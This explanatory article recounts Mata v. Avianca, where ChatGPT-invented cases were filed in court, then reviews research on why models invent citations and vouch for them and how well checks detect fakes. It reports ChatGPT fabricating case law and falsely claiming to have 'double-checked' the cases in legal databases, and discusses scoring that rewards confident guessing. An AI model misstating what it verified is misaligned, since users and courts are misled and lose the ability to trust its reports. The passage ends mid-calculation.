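# Asking a chatbot to verify its own citations: Mata v. Avianca and what followed

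## What happened in Mata v. Avianca, and when did the lawyer ask ChatGPT whether its cases were real?

*Mata v. Avianca* was a personal-injury suit in the federal trial court in Manhattan, and it is probably the best-known case of lawyers relying on court decisions that an AI program had invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty over it. The court record shows that a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real and that ChatGPT said they were. It does not establish that this exchange came before the filing, although people usually say that the lawyer asked, believed the answer, and then filed the cases.

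ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a language model, a program trained to continue text by predicting the next word or word fragment. False content that such a model produces in the form of fact is known as a hallucination. One kind of hallucination is the fabricated citation, a reference to a decision or publication that does not exist. (Lawyers have always misquoted real cases. That is a different mistake.)

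A US case citation gives the location of a published decision. In "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", 925 is the volume number, "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts, and 1339 is the page where the decision starts. The parentheses give the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. Anyone with the book, or with a database such as Westlaw or LexisNexis, can look up the citation and see what is there.

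The rule at stake was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under it, anyone who signs or files a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a claim after learning that it has no merit can also violate the rule.

### The claim and the brief

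Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, set out the facts after questioning both lawyers under oath. In August 2019, a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. Mata sued in a New York state court in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, which automatically freezes lawsuits against the debtor. After Avianca left bankruptcy, the two sides dropped that suit in January 2022, and Mata filed a new one on February 2. Avianca moved it to federal court and later asked Castel to dismiss it because it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, gives an injured passenger two years to sue, and Mata filed the new suit nearly two and a half years after his injury.

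Mata's lawyers therefore had to argue that his suit was not too late. LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023) argued that New York's three-year limit applied instead, and that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the treaty's two-year limit.

Peter LoDuca signed that document, but his colleague Steven Schwartz wrote it. Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years, nearly all in New York's state courts, and was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case. Their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. It used a cheaper service, Fastcase, and a billing error had cut off most of the firm's access to federal cases, according to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that counsel for Schwartz and the firm later filed against sanctions. So Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from his children and the press.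 He testified that he took it for "a super search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt began "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". ChatGPT agreed with him and made general remarks about the treaty and bankruptcy law, but cited no cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up." In the prompts Castel quoted, Schwartz never asked whether the law supported his argument. At the June 8 hearing, Castel asked whether Schwartz had asked ChatGPT what the law was or only for a case on his side, according to live notes that the reporter Matthew Russell Lee published in *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*.

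Real case law was against Mata. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), a passenger on a flight to Jamaica sued American Airlines after the two-year deadline and argued that the airline's bankruptcy had extended it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York held that it had not and dismissed the case. The case closely resembled Mata's and came from the neighboring federal district.

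LoDuca filed the ten-page affirmation on March 1, 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that its contents were true. He had read it for "flow" and grammar but had not read any of the cases. Schwartz had not read a full opinion for any of the invented cases either, because he had only the excerpts ChatGPT gave him. He explained in a later declaration, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that he had asked ChatGPT for "the actual cases" and each time got what it labeled a "brief excerpt".

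### "Varghese", a fabricated citation up close

The lead authority on bankruptcy was a fake case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F ...". LoDuca quoted from it at length. The quotation fits the argument perfectly, with the court concluding "We agree" after considering whether bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's time limit.

The fuller text that the lawyers later gave the court is laid out like a real opinion, with a caption, a docket number (18-13694) and a panel of three judges, Adalberto Jordan, Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham. All three judges are real. Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit. Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth, but appeals judges sometimes visit other circuits, and Maulsby and colleagues pointed to an asterisk beside his name that could suggest a visit. According to Lee's notes, Schwartz told Castel that he had looked up the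 judge, which would have confirmed that the judge was real.

The citation and docket number given for *Varghese* belong to other cases. Page 1339 of volume 925 falls in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins on page 1291 and was decided by a different appeals court. The docket number belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed to Castel that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010.

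Reading "Varghese" would also have shown that it was fake. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish." The opinion begins as Susan Varghese's wrongful-death claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had denied boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It puts his bankruptcy under Chapter 7 in one place and Chapter 13 in another, and it breaks off without a conclusion.

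The invented opinion also cites further invented opinions. Castel looked up what sits at each address:

| Case cited inside "Varghese" | Address given | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp. | 738 F.2d 1153 | Gibbs v. Maxwell House |
| Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel | 556 F.2d 713 | United States v. Clerkley |
| Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines | 92 F.3d 1074 | Two brief orders in other cases |
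| Zaunbrecher v. Transocean Offshore | 772 F.3d 1278 | Witt v. Metropolitan Life |
| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines | 516 F.3d 1237 | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States |
| In re BDC 56 LLC | 330 B.R. 466 | In re 652 West 160th LLC |

The last two could pass a check of names alone. There is a real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996, and a real *In re BDC 56*, but neither concerns the bankruptcy freeze. "Varghese" also contains correct citations to real cases that are irrelevant to the point, such as *In re Rimstat*, which is about Rule 11 sanctions for lawyers' misconduct.

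ChatGPT had produced five more such opinions for the case. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as precedent. "Miller v. United Airlines" dates United's bankruptcy to 1992, ten years too early.

### From the reply brief to the first order

Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law cited". They did not quite call the cases inventions, but they put seven of them in quotation marks and wrote that Mata had cited no "existing authority" for the bankruptcy argument. They were blunter about "Varghese", writing that they had found no case "bearing any resemblance to it". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied this passage from the docket in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*.

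LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and testified that he assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." Neither man withdrew the brief. Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several of them, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for an extra week, saying he was on vacation, when it was actually Schwartz who was away.

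Schwartz also prepared an affidavit with eight attachments, which LoDuca looked over, signed and filed on April 25. Two of the attachments were real decisions that Schwartz had printed from Fastcase. He got the other six by going back to ChatGPT and asking for copies. Willison noticed that the first five attachments were scans of ChatGPT screenshots, with a button from its interface still visible. LoDuca warned in the affidavit that the texts might be incomplete and contained only "what is made available by online database", but he did not name the database. He swore that he could not locate the ninth decision, "Zicherman", though his March brief had quoted a long paragraph from it.

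Avianca's lawyers wrote the next day that they had searched Westlaw for "Varghese" and "Miller" and found neither, and that the docket numbers led to other cases. On May 4 Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why the court should not punish them. He wrote that six of the decisions appeared to be bogus.

### The question to ChatGPT, and its missing date

Schwartz first told the court about ChatGPT in his *Affidavit* (2023), filed on May 25. He attached phone screenshots of his conversation with ChatGPT, which Castel later reprinted as Appendix B of his order. Reason's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) includes the wording of the conversation.

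Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was "a real case". ChatGPT said yes and repeated the citation. When he asked for its source, it apologized for "the confusion earlier" and said that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked whether the other cases were "fake", and ChatGPT said they were also real and were in "reputable legal databases". None of this was true. ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and, as Willison pointed out at the time, had no means of doing so.

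The screenshots carry no date, and Schwartz gave two accounts of when he took them.

In the May affidavit, Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and, in the next paragraph, that he had relied on it. He did not say when he had asked, but the natural reading is that the assurance came before the reliance. Castel read it that way and thought the affidavit "strongly suggested" that Schwartz had asked before the March filing or before the April one.

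In a declaration of June 6, Schwartz said the conversation took place after the order of May 4, which came after both filings. By then, he wrote, he "highly suspected" that Varghese was not real, and the answer "confirmed my suspicion" that ChatGPT was producing replies without regard for their truth. If his account is right, he was testing the chatbot, and its answers did not mislead anyone.

His own counsel's brief, also dated June 6, contains both versions. In the factual section, Maulsby and colleagues wrote that Schwartz asked the questions after May 4, when he already "understood" that Varghese did not exist and wanted to show how far ChatGPT would go to mislead him. A few pages later, they used the same answers as evidence of his good faith, writing that "Mr. Schwartz did not think he needed to doubt this assurance." He cannot have known that the case did not exist and also seen no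 reason to doubt that it did. The contradiction may be only careless drafting, but it did not help him.

Castel never determined when Schwartz asked ChatGPT about the cases. He called Schwartz's two accounts "shifting and contradictory explanations" and counted them as support for a finding of bad faith. He did not need to choose between them, because changing his story hurt Schwartz whichever version was true.

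So the popular version, in which Schwartz asked, received reassurance and then filed, is not established. Neither is the June version, though one detail slightly supports it. "Fake" is an odd word for a lawyer to use about his own citations before anyone has challenged them. That makes it less likely that he asked before March 1, but he could have asked at any point in the weeks between Avianca's reply and the April 25 affidavit.

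The popular version took hold while the May affidavit was the only public account, which it was for almost two weeks. The ABA Journal reported that ChatGPT "had assured Schwartz" about the cases. Hackaday's *ChatGPT v the Legal System* (2023) went further, claiming that he had done no cross-referencing "beyond asking ChatGPT whether it was sure these cases were real". Willison, working from the docket on May 27, was more careful in his summary and dated the question only to "at some point".

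Hackaday's claim is also wrong because Schwartz had looked for Varghese elsewhere. He knew of free websites where one can type in a citation and read the decision. At the hearing, Castel asked what he had found when he looked for the full opinion, and Schwartz answered, "I couldn't find it." He testified that he cited it anyway because he did not believe ChatGPT could make up cases. The testimony seems to put the search before March 1, but Castel allowed that Schwartz might have meant before April 25. Either way, he knew before making a submission to the court that he couldn't find the case, and he didn't say so. This is arguably worse for him than the conversation in the screenshots, because he disregarded the correct result of an outside check.

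The lawyer also used ChatGPT to support its own citations on one occasion that can be dated. Between April 11 and April 25, after the court ordered him to produce the opinions, he asked ChatGPT for them and filed the output. Maulsby and colleagues described this as going back "to verify the accuracy of the cases" and defended it as not unreasonable, but conceded that he should have tried a law library or a colleague with Westlaw. The popular story is therefore true in a narrower form, in which he asked ChatGPT for copies of the cases rather than whether they were real.

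### What Castel punished, and what he left alone

Castel raised sanctions on his own initiative, without a request from Avianca, so the lawyers had no 21-day grace period in which to withdraw the brief. For that reason, the law held him to a stricter standard under which carelessness was not enough. He had to find subjective bad faith, meaning that the lawyers knew they were doing wrong or deliberately avoided knowing it.

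The defense argued that Schwartz sincerely believed ChatGPT was a search engine. Maulsby and colleagues added that any lawyer would have known such a fraud "would be quickly uncovered". This is a fair point against the idea that he set out to deceive anyone on March 1. Castel answered with the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats a person as knowing something if they are aware that it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. He applied it to events after Avianca's reply as much as to the original brief, and judged each man separately.

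The judge found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March affirmation without any inquiry, since LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with this area of law. LoDuca had also sworn to the April affidavit with no basis and lied about the vacation.

Schwartz's violation was in his April affidavit, which did not disclose that he had failed to find "Varghese" or explain why "Zicherman" was missing. Castel found further evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had not mentioned ChatGPT in April, had given conflicting accounts of the screenshots, and had claimed that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, though he admitted at the hearing that his research had consisted of using ChatGPT. The firm shared liability, as Rule 11 provides in all but exceptional circumstances.

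Castel began his opinion by writing that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He also wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

The two lawyers and their firm jointly had to pay the court a $5,000 penalty, much less than some later courts have imposed. They also had to send letters to Mata and to each judge named as the author of one of the six fake opinions, enclosing the sanctions opinion and the hearing transcript. Each letter to a judge also had to include the fake opinion attributed to that judge.

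Castel declined to impose several other sanctions. He ordered no payment of Avianca's legal fees, since Avianca had not asked for any, and no compulsory training, since the firm had already arranged some. He imposed no separate sanction for dragging out the proceedings, because he did not think delay was among the harms. He did not require an apology to the judges, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology." He also concluded that the lawyers had not committed the federal crime of forging a judge's signature, as the fake opinions bore no signature or seal. In setting the amount of the penalty, he gave weight to the lawyers' clean disciplinary records, their evident embarrassment and the publicity they had already suffered.

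In a separate ruling, Castel dismissed Mata's injury suit as too late. He held that the two-year limit is a strict condition of being able to sue at all, according to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Lexplug's case summary for law students.

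## Why does a chatbot vouch for a case it has invented?

When Schwartz typed "Is varghese a real case", ChatGPT answered yes. No published study appears to have examined the internals of the model behind this answer, and the court record does not name the model. Any explanation of the answer is therefore an inference from experiments on other models, some up to two years newer.

### No record to consult

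A language model without a search tool cannot look up court decisions or go back to its training text to check anything. It keeps common patterns best from training, such as an airline as defendant, "F.3d" between two numbers, and a court and year in parentheses. ChatGPT could compose the "Varghese" citation from little more than these patterns. When Schwartz asked whether the case was real, it had only the same patterns to answer from.

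*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of which facts models get wrong. Its main example is birthdays. Nothing about a person's name predicts the date, so a model can only memorize it. Large models rarely get wrong the dates that appear often, like Einstein's, but do badly on rare ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The volume and page number of a little-cited court decision seem just as arbitrary as a birthday.

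The same paper proves a link between inventing statements and judging them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with plausible errors, half and half, and sorts them by how probable the model finds each one. Then, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

A model that missorts 10% of the mixture should produce errors at least about 20% of the time. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, one that is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and another that is small when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.) Whether Varghese is a real case is a sorting question of this kind, although Schwartz got a written answer and not a probability. If a model cannot tell real citations from plausible fakes, it will tend to invent fakes and then fail to spot them. The inequality holds in only one direction, so a model can also write a falsehood that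 it would have sorted correctly.

We don't know for certain whether ChatGPT could have searched the web for Schwartz. Neither Castel's order nor Schwartz's affidavit specifies the version he used or mentions a subscription or a web search. An earlier model than GPT-4 must have produced the original citations, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, after LoDuca had filed the brief. A View from the Wing blog post, *Lawyer Faces Sanctions After Suing Airline, Filing ChatGPT-Written Brief Without Checking Facts*, mentions that paying subscribers by then had a ChatGPT with internet access. Such a version might have existed if Schwartz asked his question after May 4, as he later said. But the answer he got is good evidence that ChatGPT did not search the web. It placed the case in two databases that did not have it, according to Castel's order of May 4, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer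 Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes.

ChatGPT could also say it had "double-checked" without searching for anything. Willison guessed that its training data contained a huge number of dialogues in which one person asks "are you sure" and the other replies that they double-checked. If he was right, the phrase came from patterns in the training data, as the citation did.

### The invented case was already in the conversation

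A model's context is the text it reads when it produces an answer, including its own earlier replies. "Varghese" was almost certainly in the context when Schwartz asked about it, because he typed only a surname and ChatGPT returned the airline, volume, page, court and year. Willison's transcription of the screenshots gives the chat's title as "Tolling Montreal Convention Statute", which also suggests that Schwartz had returned to his original research conversation. "Yes" was the more consistent continuation of a conversation that had treated "Varghese" as a decided case throughout.

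Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured how strong this pull toward consistency can be. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they refer to as ChatGPT, on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? (It always was.)
- Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? (There never was.)
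- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveler get from this city to that one? (Never.)

Both models nearly always opened with "yes" or "no" before doing any working, ChatGPT 98.40% of the time and GPT-4 95.67%. They were often wrong. ChatGPT averaged 39.87% correct and GPT-4 only 16.6%. After a wrong answer they always went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 was prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

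The researchers then extracted the false claims from these justifications and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67.37% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87.03%. In one session GPT-4 gave Senator John P. Hale's alma mater as the University of Pennsylvania, and in another it correctly gave Bowdoin. Telling the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced wrong answers. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, though, it produced a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

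On this evidence, asking in a fresh conversation would have been a fairer test for Schwartz to run, but it might still have been a poor one. GPT-4 had the information to catch a bad multiplication or a senator's wrong college, but ChatGPT may have had no information from which to conclude that "Varghese" did not exist. Willison tried a similar test on May 27, 2023, asking ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of the case. Sometimes it wrote a realistic fake, and sometimes it replied that it could not find any information. However, his prompt included the full citation, and so assumed that the case was real. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), false premises and repeated wrong answers in a context can both strengthen a model's association with invented content.

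*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models miss errors because they cannot recognize them or because the errors are in their own replies. The experiment planted identical mistakes in users' messages and in the model's own replies. A model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 was 3, but when its own reply already contained that answer, it ended its turn without correcting it.

Tsui calculated a "blind spot" from the two success rates:

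blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

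The figure is much smaller for mistakes that models made on their own. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them again as if they came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but may have been unable to recognize the rest wherever they appeared. Zhang and colleagues reported far higher rates, perhaps because their test isolated a single claim that was easy to check. An invented court case is probably closer to the errors that models cannot recognize.

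Part of the blind spot seems to come from the examples that developers use to teach models how to answer. In most of the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, whose training data are full of such corrections, had a small blind spot or even a negative one. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this cause has probably weakened since 2023. But reasoning does not give a model a record of court decisions that it lacks.

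### Scoring that rewards a guess

The pull toward consistency helps explain why ChatGPT said "yes" rather than "no", but not why it didn't say that it had no way to tell. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it admits ignorance. Guessing gives a higher expected score however small the chance of being right, as it does for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

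They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9 = −7.0, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is much better. At 90% confidence, answering also has an expected score of 0, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

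A yes/no question like Schwartz's makes guessing even more attractive, because a blind guess has a decent chance of being right. "Yes" is probably the better guess, since most cases people mention are real.

This argument about incentives does not show that different scoring would have changed ChatGPT's answer. It has some support from an OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint. In the chart, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after basic training, but matched it less closely after the later training that turned it into a chatbot. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which can score its own models however it likes. They would presumably reply that a cautious model would still do worse on everyone else's benchmarks.

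### Familiar names

Developers train chatbots to decline questions they cannot answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how this works and how it fails inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They could then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the answer changed.

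Some features push the model toward saying that it can't answer, and they seem to be on by default when a user asks a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model said basketball. When researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

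The mechanism also failed without any such interference, producing a citation error. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known people and known answers, even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

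The ImageNet paper is real, and only the attribution is false. Mata's brief similarly attached the name of a real case, "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", to a false citation. "Varghese" was not a real case, but China Southern Airlines and the Eleventh Circuit are familiar names, and by the time Schwartz asked, the conversation had made "Varghese" familiar too. Familiarity from a conversation may also switch off a refusal, but that is a guess, because Lindsey and colleagues studied names that a model knew from training.

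The researchers' account is also incomplete for the model they did study. Their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change an answer. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter article about the same research, says that model developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

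### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want or believe, fits this exchange only partly. Schwartz surely wanted "Varghese" to be real, but his questions showed doubt, most of all when he asked whether the other cases were "fake", and ChatGPT kept vouching for them.

Sycophancy may lead a chatbot to confirm an invented case when the user sounds hopeful, or to retract a real one when the user sounds doubtful. A chatbot could in principle apologize for citing *Ireland v. AMR*, the real decision that went against Mata's argument, and retract it if a user questioned it skeptically enough. The more an answer depends on the user's attitude, the less useful it is as evidence about the case.

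Tsui's experiment had a different purpose, but it gives a rough measure of how much models defer to users. The models did not always defer, since on average they were better at correcting a user's error than their own. When the user's message had given a wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, reached the right one on 95.8% of very simple questions and 62.5% of a set of harder mathematical problems. The second figure does not measure sycophancy alone, because harder problems lower the score whether or not the model defers. A persistent user would probably have more influence when the question is whether a court decided a case in 2019, because the model cannot work that out for itself as it can a mathematical answer.

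### Whether ChatGPT "lied"

Fortune (2023) reported that both lawyers blamed ChatGPT at the sanctions hearing for tricking them. Willison called ChatGPT's statement that the cases were in legal databases "a flat out lie". In the same post, he described chatbots as "role-playing conversation simulators" that produce the most likely continuation of a text. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because lying ordinarily means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead, and producing a likely continuation requires neither that belief nor that aim.

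The snowballing experiment offers some support for the word. GPT-4 asserted claims in one session that it rejected in another, so in some sense it had the correct information. Zhang and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks when they describe this. But their experiment shows only that the answer depends on the context, and they found no sign of an intention to deceive. For "Varghese", it is not clear that ChatGPT had the correct information in any context.

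"Bluff", the word Kalai and colleagues use for a student's confident guess, is probably more accurate than "lie", since someone who bluffs need not know that the answer is wrong. Schwartz's June account of a chatbot answering without regard for truth is similar. ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked could more plausibly be called a lie, because the claim concerned its own actions and gaps in its legal knowledge cannot excuse it. But Willison's explanation, that people often say this when questioned, accounts for the claim without any intent to deceive.

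The choice of word matters in practice because a more searching question could have revealed that the case was fake only if ChatGPT had that information and withheld it. If it had no information about the case, no wording would have helped, and Schwartz had to check another source.

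## How well do models detect invented citations, and which checks work?

Language models often have some information about which of their citations are invented. In 2023, researchers showed that asking repeated questions in separate sessions could reveal much of this information.

### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested six models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, on computer science references. The procedure was the same for each model:

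1. The model listed five existing titles on each of 200 topics, making 1,000 titles.
2. The researchers searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. (Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.)
3. They asked the model directly whether the title existed, ten times over, and recorded the share of yeses.
4. They also asked indirectly, requesting the names of the authors in three separate sessions. The same model then estimated how far the lists overlapped.

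The indirect question is based on how detectives interview witnesses separately and compare their stories. A model should name the same authors each time if the reference was in its training data, but its answers should vary if it is making them up. In the paper's example, a model attributed one survey to Mark Braverman and three colleagues in one session, and to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another.

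GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The researchers measured each method by the chance that it would score a random real title higher than a random invented one. Guessing would give 50%. With GPT-4, the simplest direct question reached 88.7% and the indirect question, which asked about authors, reached 87.8%. ChatGPT did better with the indirect question than with any direct one. No method worked well on the smaller open models.

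All six models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still the best evidence that a model can have usable information about its own inventions, because each model judged titles it had made up. For a court case, the equivalent would be to ask in several new conversations who the judges were or what happened to the plaintiff, and compare the answers. The text of "Varghese" already failed this kind of consistency test, because its plaintiff changes.

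Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times, because they had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" would probably also pass a consistency check, because it is a real case name with a false citation. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and noted that publication indexes would detect fakes more accurately. The expense is probably a smaller problem at today's prices.

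### Schwartz's question, put to fake cases

In an appendix to *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) report the experiment closest to what Schwartz did. They gave models the name, citation and year of an invented case and asked whether it was "a real case", allowing only yes or no. The invented cases combined plausible party names with a suitable volume and page, as in "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". In the main study, they asked the same question about real cases.

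| Court | GPT-3.5: yes to fake cases | GPT-3.5: no to real cases | GPT-4: yes to fake cases | GPT-4: no to real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 66% | 0.4% | 0% | 20% |
| Courts of appeals | 80% | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| District courts | 97% | 0.1% | 7% | 17% |

GPT-3.5 answered yes to almost every question. The tested version was from June 2023, the month of the *Mata* sanctions hearing, and "Varghese" was supposedly an appeals case. So if Schwartz was using a similar model, asking again in a new conversation would probably have given him the same false assurance.

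GPT-4 accepted roughly four in five of the real cases and could evidently tell many of them from these fakes. That is much better than Dahl and colleagues allow when they write that it merely had the opposite bias and preferred to deny that any case exists. However, the researchers made up the fakes, and a name like "SolarFlare Technologies" may be easier for the model to spot than a plausible-sounding one it generated itself.

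They also measured confidence by asking a model each question ten more times and counting how often it repeated its original answer. Across their legal questions, the models were more consistent than accurate. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 but was more overconfident. A lawyer who gets the same yes five times in a row therefore has weaker evidence than it seems.

### What newer studies found

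How many citations a model invents in the first place matters too. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 academic citations from four models working without a search tool. They then looked for each one in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two large databases of publications, and scored the closest record:

score = 0.60 × title match + 0.20 × author match + 0.15 × year match + 0.05 × venue match

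A citation counted as existing if it scored 0.85 or above, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and as unresolved in between. The highest share of existing citations under any set of instructions was 47.5%, from Claude Sonnet when asked for a survey of a field. With ordinary instructions, the share was 38.1% for Claude Sonnet, 23.5% for GPT-4o, and below 10% for two small open models. When the researchers asked for recent publications only, it fell to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models nearly always gave dates in the requested range, but the researchers could not confirm most of the publications.

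Unresolved citations were not necessarily fabricated. They made up between 36% and 61% of all citations, depending on the model and instructions. A citation with a real title and the right year but entirely wrong authors and venue would score 0.75, for example. When Zhao and colleagues checked 35 unresolved citations by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they could not tell whether the other 15 were real.

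Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested detection directly. One of their test sets contains 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones, all from real manuscripts and scholarly records. "Fake" is a broad label here, since it includes real papers cited with the wrong author, venue or year. The results on this set were:

| Checker | Fakes missed | Real references called fake |
|---|---|---|
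| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 48% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detection service | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (open) | 50% | 38% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (open) | 80% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 82% | 11% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 5% | 5% |

The ranking of the commercial models is unreliable. On a second set, for which the researchers made 2,500 fakes by altering real references, GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected none of the 3,586 real references, compared with almost half on the first set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, rejected 94% of them. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. The three commercial models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

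CiteAudit's system, in the last row, searches the web and scholarly databases, then has Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, compare the reference with what it found. The system missed about a fifth as many fakes as Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers tested their own system on their own benchmark, so the result may overstate its advantage, but access to records seems to have mattered more than the quality of the model.

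### How much a "yes" is worth

A check can catch some fakes and still leave a lawyer with little reason to trust the citations that pass. Suppose, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, that a chatbot has supplied 1,000 citations and 400 are fabricated. Asked about each one, the model says "real" to 95% of the real citations and 70% of the fabricated ones. It then approves 570 real citations and 280 fabricated ones, so the chance that an approved citation is fabricated is

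280 ÷ (570 + 280) ≈ 33%

The lawyer started at 40%, so the model's approval has barely helped.

Now suppose that the lawyer looks up all 1,000 in a database, which contains 95% of the real citations and wrongly matches 2% of the fabricated ones. It finds 570 real citations and 8 fabricated ones:

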